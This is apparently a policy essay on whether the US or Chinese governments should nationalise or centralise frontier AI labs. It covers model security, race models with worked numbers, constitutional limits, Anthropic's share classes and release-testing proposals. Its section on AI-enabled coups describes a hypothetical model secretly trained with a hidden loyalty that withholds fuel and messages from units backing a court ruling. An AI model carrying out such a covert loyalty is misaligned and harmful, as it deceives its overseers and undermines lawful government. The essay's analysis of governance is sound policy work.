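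However, a government can protect labs without controlling them, as *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, points out. Washington could provide strong security to several labs, or legally require the companies to pay for it themselves. Merging the labs would leave fewer security systems to attack, but the combined project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start earlier. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to watch. Forethought expects a merger to protect model weights more reliably from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than from China.

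Protecting the weights also helps only while a rival can't build something similar. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that a few engineers at one start-up needed only months to build effective software for directing AI models, so secrecy about such work gains little. Chinese models are already so close behind that a theft today would save China months rather than years. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of months could decide a war once AI is powerful enough. If he is right, the government has good reason to impose strict security rules now, but it could impose them on every lab without taking over any.

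### Stopping a dangerous project

A government can order every lab in the country to stop at once, which no lab can do. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Aschenbrenner imagined researchers who no longer understand some of their safety measurements and want to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest China has stolen their model. A company facing that choice would also have to worry about its competitors and investors. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he wasn't confident that a government project would make them well.

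The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable model showed both how quickly officials can stop a model and how blunt that power can be.

A government with the power to stop a project may choose not to use it. Forethought warns that if a state centralises AI development to beat China, its leaders will find it politically harder to slow down at the critical moment, even if their lead has grown. They would have told the public for years that coming second was the greatest danger.

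Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a central project, but sets out what would make one safer:

- Technical staff and project leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. Without one, work would still stop at fixed checkpoints until the developers had made a positive case that the next stage was safe.
- A board of technical experts would approve or reject new training runs, and Congress would make its decisions binding.
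- A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not also be the ones measuring them.
- Staff could dissent through a representative who kept their names secret, and someone would have to resolve the complaint rather than merely file it.
- Urgent warnings would travel through a special channel. American intelligence agencies built one in 1959, and within a year it had cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

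These are sensible proposals, but the administration has made its own AI testing centre less open and reportedly brought it closer to the White House. An administration that won't protect the independence of a small testing centre seems unlikely to give a board of experts a veto over its most important defence project.

### Who authorised the labs?

Nobody elected the people who run AI labs, and outsiders have few ways to challenge their decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that under the labs' voluntary safety commitments, the labs themselves define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and no outside body had the power to demand an explanation. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, even OpenAI's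 Sam Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project".

Ackerman (2026) makes the democratic argument for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model only if it risked killing more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a limit on one regulator's powers doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But he has a point that a company proposed the threshold for its own regulation.

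In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would nationalise the labs only after they fail commercially. They would turn the research side into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run the data centres like public utilities. They expect this to end the duplicate training runs that labs now use to compete for investors. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs, so a state could also build its own lab without taking over the private ones.

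The best reply to these advocates is that state control gives power to officials, not necessarily to voters. The White House wrote its 2026 testing framework in secret, without a vote in Congress. Aschenbrenner saw this danger too. He noted that even the vice-president hadn't known about the Manhattan Project, and he wanted the Senate to confirm the leaders of an AI version. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that state ownership would not stop employers from using AI to cheapen labour. If the problem is a lack of public consent, a published law that binds every lab would do more to solve it than a government shareholding or a private letter.

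### A model of the race

Advocates of a single project also hope to end the race between domestic labs, in which each cuts its precautions for fear that another will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

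A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The second team then has to decide whether to overtake the leader by taking more risk:

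1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead, where the lead is the gap in capability.
2. If it does this, it wins the race and can expect a payoff of almost *s* − lead.
3. If it doesn't, the leader wins, and the second team can expect *s* × (1 − enmity).
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* > lead/enmity.

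The leader can therefore choose a safety level *s* of up to lead/enmity, with a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The leader is safer when its lead is larger and enmity is lower.

Suppose one American company leads another by 0.1 and the enmity between them is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second company could win by choosing one just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.35 from losing, so it would take the risk. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.33, where the second company gains nothing by overtaking.

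Now suppose Washington merges the two companies, and Beijing responds with a national project of its own. The American lead is 0.2, twice the gap between the companies, but enmity has risen to 0.9. The leader's safety level falls to 0.22. At that level of enmity, the merger makes the world safer only if the American lead is greater than 0.3.

| Invented case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
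|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American companies | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two national projects | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Two national projects, larger lead | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| American companies with a hostile Chinese lab close behind | 0.15 (over the Chinese lab) | 0.9 | 0.17 | 83% |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a real lab's lead or enmity on these scales. The table shows only how the two can offset each other.

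The last row matters most for the present debate. The comparison between the first two rows assumes that China wasn't a serious competitor before the merger. If a hostile Chinese lab was already only 0.15 behind, the leading American company could not have maintained a safety level of 0.33, because the Chinese lab would have overtaken it. (The original model gives every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when enmity differs between teams.) In that case, a merger that raised the lead to 0.2 would reduce the danger slightly, from 83 to 78 per cent. The dispute is partly about whether centralisation would create a hostile race between states or only consolidate one side of an existing race.

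That race clearly exists to some extent already, since the American and Chinese governments both talk about winning. But the contest is still mostly between companies that want customers and prestige. China's government might see an American state project as a military threat, even though it doesn't see a new version of ChatGPT as one.

### What other race models add

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, which is an argument for mergers. In a version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and enmity is at its maximum, two teams might each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams only 0.2. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

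The effect of secrecy is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their own surprise, that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities. A state project that hid its progress might therefore make the race safer. But secrecy does harm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms try to keep to a shared pace. The longer a firm can hide a new AI model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. The two results are compatible because the race Armstrong and colleagues studied has no agreement to break. A government that hopes to negotiate limits with a rival has reason to show that rival more of its work.

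A merger may also be unnecessary. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development ends in disaster less than about 52 per cent of the time, both choose it. Between about 52 and 92 per cent, both being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes. In that range, each developer would choose safety if it could trust the other to do the same. A regulator could provide that assurance by inspecting both companies, without owning or merging them. Below about 52 per cent, inspection alone wouldn't be enough, and the regulator would have to punish unsafe development.

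The 2013 model also assumes that precautions always slow development, whereas customers often prefer reliable models. Forethought adds that competing labs have reason to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The 2013 model also treats enmity between competitors as fixed, although governments can negotiate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two competing countries, argues that self-interest alone could lead them to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

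Merging the labs' chips might also fail to increase the American lead. Forethought thinks that bureaucracy and reduced innovation could cancel out the gain in computing power, and that China might centralise too or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Finally, in the 2013 model every success is worth 1 to the winner, whatever the winner does with the AI, so it can't represent a project that keeps its AI under perfect control and uses it to seize power.

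### AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do much of their work would remove some of this protection against coups. Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger and the general loss of pluralism.

Forethought argues that a single project would make a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves, because they would have no competitors with similar systems and no commercial reason to sell their own. They could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person or faction while appearing to behave normally, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect this. The project would also work much more closely with the president than several companies could.

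Suppose the project's model handles the army's supplies, police communications and the government's payroll, and its director has secretly trained it to favour the president's orders over the courts'. When a court rules that the president has lost an election, the model delays fuel for units that support the court and fails to deliver their messages, and nobody has to give a soldier an illegal order. If another company had supplied the police system, the director would have had to corrupt that model too, and engineers at either company might have noticed.

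Aschenbrenner used the same danger to argue for government control. He thought the head of a private lab could gain the power to overthrow the US government without needing the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He argued that society controls nuclear weapons through one chain of command, backed by laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting several companies have arsenals.

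This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence to a few chief executives, but the nuclear comparison fails in an important way because AI, unlike a bomb, could run a ministry or replace a general who refuses an order. AI could therefore weaken the safeguard that Aschenbrenner relies on, and a president could use it this way as easily as a company could.

Forethought suggests ways to limit a single project's power. The project could, for example, do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. These measures would help, but a government could reverse them once it was powerful enough to ignore them. Forethought hadn't seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

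Forethought's conclusion is tentative and partly reflects its view of other risks. It puts the probability of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, at less than 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. Each separate project is another opportunity for such a disaster, so someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent might reasonably accept a greater chance of dictatorship to have fewer projects. Nobody has good evidence for either number, and no AI-enabled coup has taken place.

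Weaker forms of state control bring some of the same risk. A government that sees every lab's best model before the public does, and can decide who else gets it, has a small head start. But as long as several labs exist, no model is the only one of its kind, and other experts can check the models for hidden loyalties.

### Political misuse and lost talent

Officials can misuse an AI lab without attempting a coup. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in June 2026 that officials with influence over labs would use it to shape models' output. He pointed to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' jokes about Trump. An official could put similar pressure on an AI company without owning its models.

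Thierer also expects cronyism. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it already supervises. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing it was the only way to help passengers. An AI regulator that depended on three labs for national defence might similarly overlook their faults and keep out a safer competitor.

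Private owners can also slant their models, and large companies can capture a regulator without any state control. Thierer's preferred remedies, general rules and broad taxes, would still need regulators. But political pressure on one company's model does less harm when people can turn to a competitor's, so this objection to state control is strongest against a single project.

His other main argument, that state control would slow innovation, isn't clearly an argument about safety. A bureaucratic project that took twice as long to reach a dangerous capability would give safety researchers twice as long to prepare for it, provided nobody else got there first. If the delay only let a less careful competitor take the lead, the world would be worse off.

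Staff may be harder to replace than chips. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Some would stay for the mission, and the lab they imagine is failing commercially, so it would be cutting pay anyway. But if private labs survive and pay far more, the state would end up with a weaker lab and no control over the strongest models. It would probably lose safety researchers too, since other labs want them. A government could prevent this by restricting where researchers may work or travel, as China has begun to do, though talented people might then avoid the field.

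### The kind of state matters

Belfield compared a private project, a national one and a joint project led by the United States with democratic allies. He ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
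| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings reflect Belfield's judgement rather than measurements, and he probably favoured the allied project, which he ranked first five times, because he was proposing it. His comparison of private and national projects is more informative. He expects a national project to be more secure and less prone to accidents than a private one, but more likely to provoke other states and easier to misuse. How much easier it is to misuse depends on four institutions that vary greatly between countries.

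**Courts** let a lab challenge a mistaken or vindictive order. American courts let Anthropic do this in 2026, though slowly and only in part. A Chinese lab has no comparable way to contest a decision by the party leadership.

**Elections** let voters remove leaders who misuse AI, but they work slowly and only if voters know about the misuse. They offer little protection if leaders can use the same AI to manipulate or cancel elections.

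A **free press** is the main reason outsiders know anything about the private letters and requests of 2026. Chinese newspapers can't safely investigate such matters. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a register of every programme that uses frontier AI. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence, so reporters and legislators would at least know what to ask about.

Expert civil servants have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and they need enough job security to tell a president or party secretary unwelcome news. Without them, a government with the power to stop a project won't know when to use it. Expertise alone doesn't give an agency that power. Neither China's standards bodies nor Britain's AI Security Institute is known to be able to stop a launch over the risk of losing control of a model.

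China's party-state can probably stop a lab faster than any democracy can, and if its leaders became seriously worried about losing control of AI, that speed might prevent a disaster. But nobody inside the country could reliably correct them if they ignored the danger or used the AI against their own citizens. The United States has stronger courts and a freer press, but its officials currently lack enough independent expertise to run a project safely. Even if a lab hands control to a careful administration, that power and any model weights will pass to the next one, which may be less careful.

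An allied project would reduce this dependence on one country, because several governments would have to agree to any dangerous or abusive use. Forethought tentatively concludes in a later note that an international project is feasible and desirable. Joint decisions would be slower, though, and more people would have access to the weights. Belfield rules out a joint project with China because of the risk of espionage, so the most dangerous rivalry would remain.

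A democracy with all four institutions has less need to take control of its labs, since it can pass laws on security, testing and emergency pauses and expect companies to obey them. The main exception is an emergency that develops faster than a legislature can act. Even then, a law passed in advance could let officials stop any lab for two weeks and require a judge to approve a longer pause.

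## What pushes governments toward fuller control, and what restrains them?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government had taken over a leading AI lab by early December 2026, although several events that might have provoked a takeover had at least partly happened. The usual obstacles to a takeover, such as its cost and the US Constitution, protect a lab's owners much better than its freedom to make decisions.

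### The triggers

In June, the Cairo Review listed four developments that could push Washington towards direct control of the labs and five that could push Beijing.

| Government | Trigger | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A model crosses a recognised danger threshold | Largely met for hacking, by Mythos |
| Washington | Officials learn of a major advance too late, or can't evaluate it | No clear public case |
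| Washington | The military depends on frontier models | Partly met |
| Washington | A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | Not met, though Chinese labs are close behind |
| Beijing | An indispensable lab resists the state | No known case |
| Beijing | A major safety or political incident | No clear public case |
| Beijing | War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to chips | Partly met, by US chip restrictions |
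| Beijing | American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms | Partly met, by Mythos |
| Beijing | Labs rely on foreign computing or capital that Beijing can't control | Partly met by the Manus sale, which Beijing undid |

The American government may soon find it harder to see what the labs are doing. Anthropic told investors in October that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as a result. Officials who test a model shortly before its release would probably know even less about how the lab had been using it.

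The military now depends more on frontier AI but less on any one lab. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. The one lab known to have openly refused its government is American, although the Cairo Review lists resistance by an indispensable lab as a reason for fuller control only in Beijing's case. Washington replaced Anthropic instead of seizing it, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply similar models. Competition between labs therefore restrains nationalisation, but that restraint would disappear if one lab pulled far ahead. The NSA's use of Mythos during the Pentagon's ban suggests that officials already make exceptions for the best model.

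The American and Chinese governments also react to each other. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington won't let a lab's values override national security. American analysts often see Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning, which seems right, since no takeover has followed.

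### The Constitution and the price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of America's steel mills just before a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and it had declined to give presidents that power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

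A president who seized an AI lab by decree would face the same objection. But Congress could authorise the seizure, and in a real emergency it might do so within days. The steel case also gives a lab little protection from measures that already have some basis in statute. Lutnick cited the 2018 export-control law when he restricted Anthropic's models, so the government could argue that it was acting with Congress's permission.

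How quickly courts rule matters more for an AI lab than it did for the steel mills. The government held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling and could return them in much the same condition. In that time at a lab, officials could copy the model weights, and no court could be certain of recovering every copy.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which usually means the market price. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for taking the labs from their owners for "$20 and bus fare", which American courts would almost certainly not allow.

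Buying Anthropic at its market price would be enormously expensive for a government. The company sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed just above $97 on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times the $8.9 billion the US government put into Intel. Even a 51 per cent stake would cost almost $900 billion.

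The government would also take on Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter, though its revenue has been growing very quickly.

These sums make a purchase unlikely, but they don't stop a government from controlling a lab's decisions. Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's newest models offline without the government buying any shares.

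### Two shares that control Anthropic

Anthropic wrote an unusual set of voting rights into its charter before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the sale, describes five classes of stock:

- Class T is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust uses it to elect a majority of the board.
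- Class F is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. All of it together carries at most 49.9 per cent of the vote.
- Class N has no votes except where the law requires them, and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.
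- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, who can vote only on a few matters.

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no end date, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

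These rules protect Anthropic well against a hostile investor. Someone who bought every public share would still lose every contested vote to the founders and couldn't remove the trust's directors. OpenAI has a similar defence, because its nonprofit foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company but appoints the whole board. Kremlin allies gained control of VKontakte by buying shares, but that would not work at either lab.

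A government order binds a company without a shareholder vote, and directors chosen by a trust have to obey the law like any others. Anthropic's trust already existed in June, and it didn't protect the company from Lutnick's letter.

Anthropic's corporate structure is more useful when the company may lawfully refuse a government demand. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh its stated purpose against profit. Shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's business back would find it very hard to force the company to drop its last two use restrictions. But the founders and trustees are few enough that officials could pressure each of them.

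Concentrated control, though designed to keep out investors, might even make a seizure cheaper, because the state would have less to take. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a government taking only the Class T and Class F shares, which together control the company but carry no claim to profits. Porcaro thinks their owners would be owed some compensation, because control is valuable, but perhaps far less than the whole company is worth. Public shareholders might have a weak claim, since Anthropic had warned them that the trust could act against their interests. The idea is speculative. Porcaro expects lawsuits and a sceptical court, and a president would probably still need Congress's approval.

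### Staff who can leave

A government can seize a lab's computers, but it can't make researchers do their best work. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on several years of technical work at a frontier lab to imagine what would happen if officials tried:

1. The government forces the lab to retrain a model that refuses military tasks. The lab complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop working late and become more cautious.
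2. Three or four senior researchers leave within about a month, and the lab has to reorganise their teams.
3. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered.
4. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats. By then the best models come from somewhere else.

The financial part of jhallard's story doesn't match what happened to Anthropic, which was valued at $1.5 trillion less than nine months after Hegseth announced its designation. But officials never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, the step that starts the decline in the story, so the main prediction remains untested.

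Staff protests have had limited effect so far. In February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the limits that Anthropic was defending, but OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal anyway. Such a letter is much more powerful if its signatories are prepared to resign. Researchers in California can change jobs easily because the state doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, but changing jobs doesn't help them avoid a demand that applies to every lab, such as the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. Foreign researchers also need visas, which officials can delay. And once objectors leave, the lab has fewer people to resist the next demand.

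The threat that researchers will leave is an even weaker restraint in China, where leading researchers reportedly need permission to travel. They can resign, but may only be able to move to another Chinese lab. Beijing still needs them to do good work, and the Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could fall behind if it lost its best people, even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing's need for talent restrains it more than the courts or the purchase price would.

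Automation could weaken this restraint in both countries, so either government might only have to wait for labs to automate. As jhallard points out, a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier.

### Cloud companies as a point of control

Labs rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies, which can therefore see problems early and stop a model from running. In the Fable case, Amazon found the weakness, and its cloud division also alerted US officials, according to reports cited by the Cairo Review. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators". Amazon had reason to protect Anthropic, as one of its investors and suppliers, so its warning may have been sincere. Telling the government about a serious flaw can also be responsible. Still, Anthropic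 had no control over what officials did with the information.

A government could also ask a cloud company to cut off a lab, which would avoid a direct confrontation. Cloud companies have government contracts to lose. Hegseth's February ban on commercial activity with Anthropic could have made Amazon and Google choose between their Pentagon contracts and selling computing power to the lab. Anthropic could fight that public order in court, but a private request would be much harder to challenge.

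But cloud companies also depend on the labs. Losing a customer that has promised to spend $895 billion would be very expensive, so they have good reason to oppose measures that would ruin a lab. Using several suppliers also gives the lab some protection, unless officials approach all of them.

### A public process for releases

Both OpenAI and Anthropic want Congress to replace improvised control with a law that applies to all the leading labs. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his June order, proposes that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's testing centre would run the evaluations once it had enough money, staff and computing power.

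The centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its legal deadline, the lab could release its model without penalty. The lab would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wants annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a federal law that overrides state rules on the same risks.

Anthropic would give the government more power, because the bill it drafted would let regulators block a model that risked a large enough disaster.

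In the Fable dispute, OpenAI's approach would have let the centre report the weakness and recommend a fix, but Anthropic could still have gone ahead with the release. Under Anthropic's approach, regulators could have stopped the release, but only after finding that the weakness created a risk above the bill's threshold for deaths or damage. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a reckless lab, because a published warning may not stop one, while OpenAI's is safer if the officials are reckless. Neither would prevent another private letter unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against models.

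The R Street Institute opposes government control of AI in general, arguing that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central management in the name of safety. This is a fair warning about how government powers can grow, but officials are already restricting releases without a law, and a narrow statute could reduce their discretion.

A more serious objection is that the process could become a means of capture. Mandatory testing would give the government every leading model before the public had it. Even a centre without a veto could hurt a lab by publishing a damaging report just before a share sale, and a lab that feared this might agree to unrelated demands. OpenAI wants the centre's director to report to a senior Cabinet member and the White House to coordinate the centre's staffing. This would give the centre more influence within the government but make it less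 independent of the president.

The labs could capture the process too. OpenAI suggests that AI researchers serve temporary terms in government, which would bring in scarce expertise but could make the federal centre reluctant to criticise the researchers' former employers. Overriding state laws would also remove other regulators who might act if the centre became too lenient.

Deadlines and published findings would make both kinds of capture harder to hide. Second opinions would too, and OpenAI proposes letting labs get them by sharing their models with outside testers before or during the government's review. But the centre would also certify the organisations that carry out the required periodic assessments, so a captured centre could choose who is in a position to criticise it. Congress could give the director a fixed term, which would matter because the centre lost two directors in 2026.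 However, the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so that protection might be struck down if challenged.
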